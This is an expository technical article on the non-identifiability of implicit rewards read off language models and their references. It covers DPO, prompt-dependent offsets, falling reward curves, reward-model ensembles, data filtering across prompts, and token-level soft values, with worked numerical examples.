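# Non-identifiability of implicit language model rewards: prompt offsets, token-level shaping and reward scale

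## How a reward is read off a language model and its reference

An implicit reward is a score for a language model's responses, calculated by comparing the model before and after fine-tuning. The score is positive if fine-tuning made a response more probable and negative if it made the response less probable. The calculation uses a result from reinforcement learning: under a common training objective, every reward has exactly one best model, and the formula for that model can be rearranged to calculate a reward from it. But many different rewards share the same best model, so the calculation gives only one of them, and we can't tell from the two models whether it is the one the developers used.

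### Policies, references and the penalty between them

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The text it starts from is the prompt, x, and the text it adds is the response, y. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and the product of these probabilities along the way is the probability of the whole response:

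π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. If a whole response counts as one action, the distribution π is a policy.

The recipe for training such a policy on human judgments goes back to Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues' *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They showed people four continuations of the same text and asked which was best. They used those choices to train an explicit reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number r(x, y). Then they trained the language model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, to write responses with a high r.

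Maximising r and nothing else goes badly, for a reason that Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, spell out. The policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single top-scoring text. This happens even if r captures human preferences perfectly. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the model they had started with. That starting model is the reference policy, π_ref, and for a given prompt the objective is

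J(π) = (expected reward under π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over responses drawn from π. (All logarithms here are natural.) It is zero when the two policies coincide and grows as they separate. The KL coefficient β determines how much extra reward is needed to justify a given departure from π_ref. Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty to keep some variety in the output and to hold the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are meaningful. In their style tasks, the penalty also had to keep the text coherent, because the labelers judged only style.

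### The best policy, forwards and backwards

The objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, define

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The second line takes the reference policy, multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β), and divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities again sum to one. To see that this is the best policy, solve the second line for r and put the result into the objective. Everything then collapses to

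J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r)

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is at most zero, with equality only when π equals π_r. So π_r is the unique optimum, and its score is β log Z(x). Ziegler and colleagues already used this formula for π_r, and Korbak and colleagues interpreted it as Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence.

The same step, solving for r, is the inversion on which implicit rewards depend. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, made it famous:

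r(x, y) = β · log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The log of the bracketed part is the log ratio, which is how much fine-tuning raised or lowered the response's log-probability. Anyone who can query both models for log-probabilities can compute it for any response. The implicit reward is β times the log ratio. The remaining term, β log Z(x), is the same for every response to a given prompt.

The partition function Z(x) cannot be computed in practice. It is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses, so computing it seems to require the very reward one is trying to find. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that it is enough to know how the rewards of those responses are distributed, without knowing which response earned which reward. Even when the reward function is known, computing Z(x) exactly means summing over every possible response. Ziegler and colleagues'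 style tasks used continuations of 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which makes about 10¹¹³ possible responses to a single prompt.

### Four responses and a uniform reference

A toy example with one prompt and two tokens, a and b, illustrates all of this. Every response is two tokens long, so the possible responses are aa, ab, ba and bb. The reference policy picks each token with probability 1/2, so each response has probability 1/4. Let β = 1, and let the rewards for the four responses be ln 4, ln 2, 0 and 0, respectively.

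| Response | Reward r | Reference probability | exp(r/β) | Policy probability | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 1.386 | 1/4 | 4 | 1/2 | 0.693 |
| ab | 0.693 | 1/4 | 2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| ba | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/8 | −0.693 |
| bb | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/8 | −0.693 |

Z is the average of 4, 2, 1 and 1, which is 2. Multiplying each reference probability by exp(r/β) and dividing by 2 gives the policy. Under this policy, the first token is "a" with probability 3/4, and if it is, the second token is also "a" with probability 2/3.

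The optimal policy balances a high reward against staying close to the reference. Always answering aa would give the highest reward, 1.386, but the KL penalty would also be 1.386, for a net score of zero. Staying at the reference incurs no penalty and scores 0.520. The optimal policy has an average reward of 0.866 and a penalty of 0.173, for a net score of 0.693, which equals β log Z.

Someone who has only the two models and β can compute the last column of the table, but not the true rewards. Recovering those requires adding 0.693 to each entry, and that number can't be determined from the models and β. The signs in the column are also easy to misread. The reward for ba was zero, but its log ratio is negative because aa gained probability that had to come from other responses. The log ratio for ab is zero even though it earned a positive reward.

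### Where the reward came from: Bradley–Terry and DPO

People are poor at giving a text an absolute score. Ziegler and colleagues tried asking for numbers early on, found the answers inconsistent, and switched to asking for choices. Turning choices into rewards requires an assumption about how the two are related, usually the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers response y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). In the example, people would choose aa over ba 80% of the time, aa over ab two times in three, and would split evenly between ba and bb. Training an explicit reward model on such data amounts to logistic regression on reward differences, so the trained model is "not an absolute measurement device" (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). The Bradley–Terry assumption can also fail. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026),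 people's preferences are sometimes cyclic, and a single reward may not fit annotators with different tastes.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the explicit reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues noticed that the two responses in a comparison share a prompt, so that when the inverted formula goes into the Bradley–Terry model, β log Z(x) appears on both sides of the subtraction and cancels. What remains contains only quantities that a computer can evaluate. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the training loss is

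−log σ( β log [π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Minimising the DPO loss raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, with the largest updates on pairs that the current implicit reward ranks in the wrong order. DPO trains no second network and uses no reinforcement learning loop. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for the older pipeline. They also proved that restricting the reward to this form loses no generality, up to a constant for each prompt. The method spread quickly, and by early 2025 *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) had sorted its variants into a four-branch taxonomy.

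### Two questions about what is fixed

A property of the reward is identified if it has the same value in every reward consistent with the available evidence. Rewards that fit the evidence equally well form an equivalence class. Both ideas come from statistics, and Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues developed them for reward learning in general in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). They also point out that ambiguity is harmless if every reward in the class leads to the same result in the intended application. For example, if a reward is used only to retrain the same policy, many errors in it have no effect.

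"The evidence" can mean the finished policy or the preference data. Discussions of DPO tend to conflate the two, because in DPO one network is both the finished policy and the reward fitted to the preferences.

Suppose first that the evidence is preference data, that the Bradley–Terry model holds and that comparisons are unlimited. The log-odds of each choice then equal the difference between the two rewards. An 80% preference for aa over ba means a difference of ln 4, or 1.386, regardless of what is later done with a language model. According to two reviews of the statistics, in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) and in an appendix to *ResponseRank* (2025), this works only between items connected by a chain of comparisons. Annotators of language models compare only responses to the same prompt, so the rewards for each prompt have their own unknown additive constant. (The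 corresponding theorem in Skalse and colleagues leaves just one constant for all starting points together, but it assumes comparisons across starting points, which preference datasets for language models lack.) The noise in people's choices is useful because annotators who always made the same choice between two responses would reveal only the order of the responses, not the size of the gaps between them.

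When the evidence is instead a finished policy and its reference, the difference between two responses' log ratios equals the difference in their rewards divided by β, so the size of the reward gap is unknown without β. Doubling every reward in the example and setting β to 2 leaves the optimal policy unchanged. It would change people's preferences, however, and they would now choose aa over ba 94% of the time, so preference data can distinguish these two rewards even though the pair of models cannot. The models offer more in another respect, since they give a score for every possible response, including those no annotator saw.

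But that score can be called a reward only if the policy is optimal for some reward the developers cared about, and the formula doesn't show whether it is. Ziegler and colleagues could check this in one experiment because they used a known reward and estimated the optimal policy directly. After two million training samples, the number used in their main experiments, their policies still fell well short of the optimum, though longer training closed most of the gap.

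### Three freedoms

Even an optimal policy does not determine three aspects of the reward. The first is the prompt offset, because adding the same amount f(x) to the rewards of all responses to a prompt x leaves the policy unchanged. The second is how reward is divided among tokens. When rewards attach to single tokens, potential-based shaping can move reward from one token to another without changing the optimal policy, as *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows for language models. The third is the reward scale, because multiplying all rewards and β by the same positive factor also leaves the policy unchanged.

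The implicit reward is a convenient member of the resulting equivalence class because it is easy to compute, but other members are just as legitimate. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) works in a setting without a reference policy and uses the log-probability, log π, as its representative. In the example, this would give −0.693, −1.386, −2.079 and −2.079. Each value is 1.386 below the corresponding log ratio, so the ranking and the gaps are the same.

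### What people want the reward for

The simplest use of an implicit reward is to score responses. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained explicit and implicit reward models on the same data from the same starting models. The implicit ones ranked paraphrased or translated responses less accurately, but did as well or better on new subjects such as mathematics and code. The researchers also trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit reward model picked the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, but the same network never generated a correct route. This is possible because the implicit reward is a log ratio, which measures a change in probability, and a response can become many times more probable while remaining extremely unlikely.

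A recovered reward can also be used to train other models, or to help an auditor find out what a model learned to pursue. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does both. The method needs only samples from a model before and after fine-tuning. It trains a separate network to pick out the fine-tuned model's response from among several by the older model. The network's scores had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true rewards, and policies trained on them won between 48% and 52% of comparisons with the original policies. *IR³* then splits the score into interpretable features to look for reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns a high score without the quality the score should measure.

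An implicit reward can also be used to compare two models when neither descends from the other. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, treated Google's Gemma 2 as the reference and Meta's Llama 3 as the policy, and asked what reward would turn the first into the second. Because the raw log ratios gave extreme scores to junk tokens that neither model would ever write, they weighted each log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of model sizes. No one trained Gemma into Llama, so this reward describes a difference between the models and was never a training objective.

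Both of these 2026 papers get β wrong in the inversion. Beigi and colleagues divide the reward by β in the formula for the optimal policy but omit β when they solve for the reward. Christian and colleagues define β as a multiplier on the reward, so they should multiply the log ratio by 1/β, but they multiply it by β. Neither error changes the order of the responses to a prompt, because multiplying by a positive factor preserves order, but both change the apparent size of the reward.

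## The constant that depends on the prompt

The prompt offset, f(x), cannot be determined from a finished policy or from comparisons between responses to the same prompt. It is harmless in those comparisons, but it matters when people read a score on its own, combine scores from several reward models, or compare scores across prompts.

### One reward from each class

In the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards r and r′ equivalent if r′(x, y) − r(x, y) = f(x) for some function f of the prompt alone. They prove two lemmas about equivalent rewards.

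Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences because f(x) cancels in the reward differences that the Bradley–Terry model uses. The lemma also covers rankings of several responses under the Plackett–Luce model, in which a person picks the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on. The factor exp(f(x)) cancels from the numerator and denominator of each pick's probability.

Equivalent rewards also have the same optimal policy. Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies both exp(r/β), for every response, and Z(x) by exp(f(x)/β), so the factor cancels in the optimal policy.

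If β is positive and the reference policy gives every response nonzero probability, each equivalence class contains exactly one reward of the form β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], where π is a policy. This theorem is the basis for calling a language model a reward model.

For any reward r in the class, subtracting β log Z(x) gives β log [π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], by the inversion formula. The result is still in the class because β log Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so the class contains at least one reward of this form.

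Only one policy gives a reward in each class. If two policies π and π′ give rewards in the same class, those rewards differ by some f(x), so π′(y|x) = π(y|x) · exp(f(x)/β). Each policy's probabilities sum to one, so summing both sides over all responses gives 1 = exp(f(x)/β). Therefore f(x) is zero, and the two policies are the same.

The implicit reward is therefore a canonical form, one agreed representative of its class. The rule that picks it out is that probabilities sum to one. Since π = π_ref · exp(r/β) for this reward, the rule amounts to

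E_ref[exp(r(x, y)/β)] = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) = 1

In the four-response example, the implicit rewards are 0.693, 0, −0.693 and −0.693. Their exponentials are 2, 1, 1/2 and 1/2, which average to 1 under the uniform reference.

This rule sets a zero point, but the zero has nothing to do with whether a response is good. It even moves when the reference changes. Suppose that the reference had already favoured aa, with probability 0.7, and had given each of the other responses 0.1. With the same rewards as before, Z would be 3.2 instead of 2, and every implicit reward would be 0.470 lower. The response ab would go from 0 to −0.470, although its true reward had not changed. Some researchers leave the zero open for this reason. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, defines the implicit reward as β times the log ratio plus an unspecified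 function of the prompt. (For rewards attached to single tokens, potential-based shaping plays the part that the offset plays here.)

### Adding 3 to every reward

Here is the example again, with 3 added to each reward and β still equal to 1.

| Response | Old reward | New reward | exp(new reward) | Policy probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 1.386 | 4.386 | 80.3 | 1/2 | 0.693 |
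| ab | 0.693 | 3.693 | 40.2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| ba | 0 | 3 | 20.1 | 1/8 | −0.693 |
| bb | 0 | 3 | 20.1 | 1/8 | −0.693 |

The last two columns are the same as before. Every entry in the fourth column has grown by a factor of e³, and so has the partition function, from 2 to 40.2.

The prompt's soft value does change. This is the highest expected reward minus KL penalty that any policy can achieve on the prompt. It equals β log Z(x), and it rises from 0.693 to 3.693. The optimal policy's average reward rises from 0.866 to 3.866, while its KL penalty stays at 0.173. Every answer to the prompt now has a higher reward, but the increase cannot be detected from the model's answers.

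### Why the "rewards" in DPO logs fall

The code that Rafailov and colleagues published with DPO multiplies each response's log ratio by β and returns the result as "rewards". Developers plot these numbers during training, with one curve for preferred responses and another for rejected ones. Both curves often fall, which makes it look as if the model is getting worse overall.

In *From r to Q*, the 2024 follow-up, Rafailov and colleagues explain why a fall is to be expected. At the start of training the policy is the reference, so every log ratio is zero. From then on, the average log ratio over responses drawn from the reference is

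E_ref[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)] = −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

A KL divergence is never negative, so this average drops below zero as soon as the policy departs from the reference. In the example, it is (0.693 + 0 − 0.693 − 0.693)/4 = −0.173. (The divergence here runs from the reference to the policy, the opposite direction from the training penalty. The two happen to be equal in this example.)

The average log ratio falls whichever way the policy moves away from the reference. If a developer reversed the example's rewards, so that bb earned the most and aa the least, the resulting policy would have the same average of −0.173. A low average can accompany a large improvement, because for an optimal policy β · KL(π_ref ‖ π) equals the gain in the objective from training. In the example, the reference scores 0.520 and the optimal policy 0.693, a gain of 0.173.

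DPO logs average the implicit reward over the responses in the dataset, which may not resemble samples from the reference model. They do if the developers first fine-tuned the reference on the preferred responses, as the DPO paper recommends when the model that wrote the data is unavailable. The average for preferred responses then has to fall, to the extent that the reference has matched them. The 2024 paper tested this with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on summaries of Reddit posts. With this fine-tuning, the averages for preferred and rejected responses both fell while the gap between them grew. Without it, the averages showed little trend, and the one for preferred responses stayed above zero.

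Another reason not to read such a curve as a score is that the implicit reward changes whenever the policy does, as *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) points out about its own DPO-like method. Two points on the curve therefore come from two different rewards, each with its own zero. The gap between preferred and rejected responses does not depend on the offset, so it does track how well the model fits the training pairs.

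### How both responses in a pair can lose probability

A fall in the preferred responses' log-probability can also be a sign that training is going wrong. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, trained GPT-2 Medium on 100 preference pairs for 1,000 epochs, far longer than is usual in practice. The log-probability of the preferred responses fell from −247.2 after the first epoch to −308.3 at the end, making them about 10²⁶ times less probable. The rejected responses fell further, from −258.9 to −436.9, so the model still improved greatly by DPO's measure.

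This seems to conflict with the theorem. If normalisation fixes the zero, it might seem to fix the level of both responses in a pair. But normalisation applies to all responses together, and the pair is a tiny part of them. Suppose that the only training pair in the example is aa over ab, and consider two policies:

| Response | Reference | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa (preferred) | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
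| ab (rejected) | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| ba | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.475 |
| bb | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.475 |

Both policies make aa four times as probable as ab, so both have a DPO loss of 0.223, even though policy B has nearly stopped giving either answer. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this likelihood underdetermination, because adding the same constant to both log-probabilities in a pair leaves the loss unchanged. They also suggest why the probabilities usually drift downwards. A trained model starts out giving both responses far more probability than it gives meaningless text, so forgetting tends to lower them. Once the gap between the two is wide enough, the gradient almost vanishes, so little pushes them back up.

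The shift from A to B is more than a prompt offset, which would change all four implicit rewards by the same amount. The rewards of aa and ab fall by 2.303, while those of ba and bb rise by 0.642. Policy A's implicit reward is 0.470 higher for aa than for ba, while policy B's is 2.474 higher for ba than for aa. The two reward functions therefore belong to different equivalence classes. Training could produce either one because no comparison connects the labelled pair to the other responses.

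The lost probability can shift to harmful responses. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a model that learns to prefer "No" to "Never" and becomes much more likely to answer "Yes". *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes a milder pattern in a 410-million-parameter model, where probability collects on outputs the model was already confident about.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace the problem to the KL penalty. They prove that DPO's loss can also be derived from an objective that penalises departures from the reference only on the responses in the dataset. Write t for π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Each response then contributes π_ref(y|x) · t log t to the penalty, and t log t is lowest at t = 1/e, where it is negative. The penalty can't be negative when summed over all responses,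 but it can be when summed over only two, so this objective favours making both less likely. At its optimum, every response in the dataset has at most 1/e (about 37%) of its reference probability, provided that some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. DPO's loss allows this outcome but doesn't require it. The researchers propose replacing t log t with (log t)²/2, which is lowest at t = 1. In their experiments, this reduced the loss of probability and performed about as well as DPO.

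Guo and colleagues instead include the other responses in the loss. They split DPO's loss into a part that uses the preference labels and a regulariser that doesn't, and apply the regulariser to every possible response. If an optimum exists, all unlabelled responses then have the same ratio π/π_ref = C, the preferred response has a ratio above C, and the rejected one has a ratio below C. With a single pair, the preferred response must be more probable than under the reference policy, which rules out Policy B. If its ratio were 1 or less, every other ratio would be below 1, and the probabilities would sum to less than one. Summing over every response is infeasible, so the method treats all unlabelled responses as a single response, whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled ones.

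A developer who sees the implicit rewards of the preferred responses fall can't tell from the curve alone whether this is the expected drift or a shift towards answers no one wanted. Sampling responses from the model and reading them is a more direct test.

### Combining several reward models

Explicit reward models have the same free offset, which caused trouble early on for people who combined several of them. A language model in training tends to find responses that its reward model overrates. If several reward models make different mistakes, a cautious summary, such as the minimum or median score, should give less credit to a response that only one of them scores highly.

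Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Helping or Herding?* that reward models trained on comparisons can each settle on their own offset for each prompt. If the offsets differ between models, "order statistics like median and minimum are meaningless".

Suppose that three models each give a good response a score of 2, and that they give a padded response 5, 1 and 1, because the first model wrongly rewards padding. The minimum and the median both rank the good response higher. If we subtract 10 from both of the first model's scores, its ranking of the two responses doesn't change, but its scores are now always the minimum. They are −8 for the good response and −5 for the padded one, so the padded response wins. The median fails in the same way if the first model keeps its original scores while the second's rise by 10 and the third's fall by 10, because the first model's score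 is then always in the middle. In both cases, the first model alone determines the ensemble's ranking. The mean is safer against offsets, because their average adds the same amount to every response's score and leaves the ranking within a prompt unchanged.

The researchers' remedy was to add a small term to the training loss:

η · E[(r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²]

Here y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and rejected responses, and η is a small positive number. The term is smallest when the two scores add up to zero. If a prompt has one pair with a score difference of d, the model can score the responses d/2 and −d/2 without changing any predicted preference. Every ensemble member's scores then have the same zero point, the average score of the compared responses. Reward models trained on ratings of single responses don't need this term, because the ratings already fix the offset.

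With the term in place, ensembles of five models resisted exploitation better than single models, but they still failed when all five shared a blind spot.

Implicit rewards have an advantage here because DPO models that share a reference and β all satisfy E_ref[exp(r/β)] = 1, so none has a free offset. But the zero point of each model's reward still depends on the probabilities the model gives to responses that no annotator saw. Policies A and B above fit the same comparison equally well, but their scores for aa are 0.470 and −1.833. The minimum of the two would mostly reflect where each model put the probability that the comparison left unconstrained.

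### Choosing among responses to different prompts

Developers often use reward models to filter training data. They score a large pool of responses to many prompts and keep the highest-scoring ones. This compares scores across prompts, so the prompt-dependent offset affects which responses they keep.

Suppose two prompts have the same four responses. The first prompt has the example's original rewards, and the second has rewards that are 3 higher. The best four of the eight responses all come from the second prompt, with an average reward of 3.520. But the implicit rewards are identical for the two prompts, so a filter that picks the top four by implicit reward keeps aa and ab from each, with an average reward of only 2.540.

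Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured how much this matters for real reward models. They used 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which annotators rated four responses to each prompt for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4. Six open reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored all 1,512 responses. For each model, the researchers kept the 30% of responses with the highest scores and averaged their human ratings. The averages ranged from 3.20 to 3.33. Random selection would have given 2.83, and selecting the 30% with the highest human ratings would have given 3.73.

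Next, the researchers removed the prompt-level part of the scores. Two small language models wrote twelve further responses to each prompt, and the researchers subtracted the average score of those twelve from the scores of the original four. Subtracting a prompt's average is a sensible step when measuring how far apart two rewards are, since it removes an arbitrary constant. It leaves every ranking within a prompt as it was. But it made the selection worse for all six models:

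| Reward model | Training data | Share of selection replaced | Change in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | comparisons | 50% | −0.333 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | comparisons | 50% | −0.264 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | comparisons | 38% | −0.148 |
| URM-8B | ratings | 31% | −0.150 |
| ArmoRM-8B | ratings | 28% | −0.128 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | ratings | 23% | −0.066 |

Some prompts in HelpSteer have better responses than others, and subtracting each prompt's average erased that difference. The new selections included fewer responses from the third of prompts with the best-rated responses and more from the third with the worst-rated. When the researchers used a separate set of prompts to choose how much of the average to subtract, the chosen amount was almost always zero.

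The result held up fairly well elsewhere. Two closed models used as judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, lost 0.098 and 0.215 points on HelpSteer. On a test of instruction following, the share of selected responses that met all instructions fell by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six reward models. On a summarisation test, five of the six did worse, four of them clearly, and ArmoRM barely changed.

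The models in the first three rows of the table learned from comparisons, so their training loss did not constrain the offset, yet their offsets were surprisingly useful. Across HelpSteer prompts, the models' average scores had a correlation of 0.40 to 0.58 with the average human ratings. An unconstrained offset is not necessarily random, because the same features that help a network tell good responses from bad ones can also raise or lower all its scores for a prompt.

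That is still a weak basis for an absolute standard. On a second dataset, HelpSteer2, average human ratings barely differ between prompts, yet 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores was between prompts. A cutoff that kept 30% of responses on one half of HelpSteer kept 46% to 60% on HelpSteer2 for five of the six models. The subtraction also has no proven benefit for training. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fine-tuned models on data filtered with and without it and found no difference between the models.

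*Poolwise* covers explicit reward models and judges. Its algebra also applies to implicit rewards, though its numbers do not. If a policy is optimal for r, its implicit reward is r(x, y) − β log Z(x), so a log ratio already has a prompt-level quantity subtracted from it. That quantity is the soft value, a kind of average of the reference policy's rewards that weights high rewards more. When β is large, it approaches the plain average, and the log ratio becomes almost exactly the kind of score that did worse in *Poolwise*. Filtering a mixed pool by log ratios should therefore do worse in a similar way wherever prompts differ in the quality of their responses. Measuring how much worse would take a separate experiment.

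### Setting the zero during training

If the zero has to mean something, training can give it a meaning. One source is ratings of single responses. Suppose that a prompt has n responses with human ratings h_j, that the model scores them r_j, and that e_j = r_j − h_j is the error on each. The average squared error splits into two parts:

(1/n) Σ e_j² = (1/n) Σ (e_j − ē)² + (r̄ − h̄)²

Bars denote averages over the prompt's responses. Adding a constant to all the scores for the prompt changes only the second part, so that part determines the offset.

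Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used this split to test whether the offset can be taught. They trained small Qwen3 models on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts in three ways: with both parts of the loss, with the average ratings shuffled among prompts, and with the second part left out. They trained each version five times and tested the models on 1,123 new prompts.

| Model size | Pair accuracy, correct averages | Pair accuracy, no averages | Gain in selected rating over no averages | Gain over shuffled averages |
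|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 73.4% | 74.2% | 0.095 | 0.122 |
| 1.7 billion | 75.3% | 76.1% | 0.118 | 0.111 |

Pair accuracy, which the usual benchmarks for reward models report, is the share of same-prompt pairs that a model ranks as the annotators did. The models that had never seen the averages had slightly higher pair accuracy, but they selected worse responses from the pool in all five runs at both sizes. In a second experiment, on HelpSteer2 pairs, the models with correct averages again did better, finishing 0.180 points ahead of ordinary Bradley–Terry training. But they also ranked pairs more accurately, so the gain can't all be due to the offset. Information about the offset could come from ratings or from comparisons between responses to different prompts, which *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues for.

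Normalisation already fixes the zero of a policy's log ratios, so ratings can't fix it in the same way. To train a policy directly on absolute rewards, a developer has to fit β times each response's log ratio to r(x, y) − β log Z(x). This requires Z(x), which is hard to estimate from samples because a few rare, very high rewards dominate the average of exp(r/β). If rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β is 0.1, a usable estimate takes about 10⁴⁰ samples, according to *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*.

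The paper's solution is to swap the reward for one whose partition function is known in advance. For each response, the quantile reward q(x, y) is the probability that a response drawn from the reference policy would score no higher. A response that beats 90% of the reference policy's output has a quantile reward of 0.9. If ties are negligible, the quantile rewards of the reference policy's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original rewards looked like. The average that defines Z then becomes a simple integral:

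Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β · (exp(1/β) − 1)

Z is the same for every prompt. With β = 0.1, it is about 2,202, and β log Z is 0.770. Training is then ordinary regression, which moves each response's β-weighted log ratio towards q(x, y) − 0.770. The best response should become about ten times as probable as under the reference, a median one about fifteen times less probable, and one at the 77th percentile should keep its reference probability. Since each response has its own target, the probabilities of two responses can no longer fall together without increasing the loss.

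The condition about ties matters. In the four-response example, the quantile rewards are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.5, because ba and bb tie. With β = 1, the true value of Z is 2.033, while the formula gives 1.718. The paper has a separate calculation for rewards that take only a few values. (If a response is simply right or wrong, Z depends on how often the reference policy is right.)

In practice, the quantiles are estimates too. The researchers compared each training response with between 1 and 20 samples from the reference policy, and sometimes one was enough. After correction for length, their method had a higher win rate than DPO on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, in three of four combinations of model and dataset, and tied in the fourth. On LeetCode programming problems, its solutions passed 32.7% of test cases on average, against 30.2% for DPO. These results don't isolate the effect of knowing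 Z, since the method also uses the sizes of rewards, which DPO discards when it turns them into preferences.

A policy trained to the optimum in this way has no unknown offset. Anyone who has the two models and β can add β log Z to a response's implicit reward to get its quantile. But the quantile shows only how a response ranks against the reference policy's other answers to the same prompt. Adding 3 to every reward for a prompt changes none of its quantiles, and a median answer scores 0.5 whether the reference policy handles that prompt well or badly.

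## How reward can be moved between tokens

So far, each response has counted as a single action with a single reward. But a language model writes one token at a time, and the log ratio of a response is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens. Researchers use these token scores to find mistakes in a text, grade the steps of a solution and guide a search through possible continuations. The scores may differ from the rewards that the tokens earned. Those rewards can't be determined from a finished policy, because there are many ways to shift reward from one token to another without changing the best policy.

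### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

In the token-level decision process, the state s is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action a is the next token. The next state s′ is s with that token appended, so transitions are deterministic. A finished response is a terminal state, after which there is no more reward.

Reward can enter this process at different points. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, distinguish rewards for whole responses, which arrive with the last token, from rewards for each reasoning step and rewards for each token. In the standard pipeline, an explicit reward model scores the complete response, so every token before the last earns nothing. The KL penalty applies at every token, because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities:

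log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = Σ_t log [π(y_t|s_t)/π_ref(y_t|s_t)]

### From soft values to token log ratios

The soft value V(s) is the highest expected future reward minus KL penalty that any policy can achieve from state s. It is zero at a terminal state. Anywhere else, choosing token a brings an immediate reward r(s, a) and leads to a state worth V(s′). The choice of the next token is therefore the same problem as the choice of a whole response, with r(s, a) + V(s′) in place of the reward, and the earlier solution carries over:

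V(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) · exp((r(s, a) + V(s′))/β)

π(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp((r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s))/β)

The first line is the soft Bellman equation. It gives the soft values one state at a time, working backwards from the ends of the responses. Taking logarithms in the second line gives the equation on which Rafailov and colleagues base *From r to Q*:

β log [π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

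The right-hand side is the token's advantage. It is positive if the token's reward plus the soft value of the state after it exceeds the soft value of the state before it.

### The example, token by token

In the four-response example, suppose the whole reward is given at the second token: ln 4 for aa, ln 2 for ab, and 0 for ba and bb. After a first "a", the soft value is the logarithm of the average of 4 and 2, which is ln 3, or 1.099. After a first "b", it is 0. At the prompt, it is the logarithm of the average of 3 and 1, which is ln 2, or 0.693. The equation above gives the last column of this table.

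| Text so far | Next token | Reward only at the end | Reward of ln 2 per "a" | β × log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (prompt) | a | 0 | 0.693 | 0.405 |
| (prompt) | b | 0 | 0 | −0.693 |
| a | a | 1.386 | 0.693 | 0.288 |
| a | b | 0.693 | 0 | −0.405 |
| b | a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | b | 0 | 0 | 0 |

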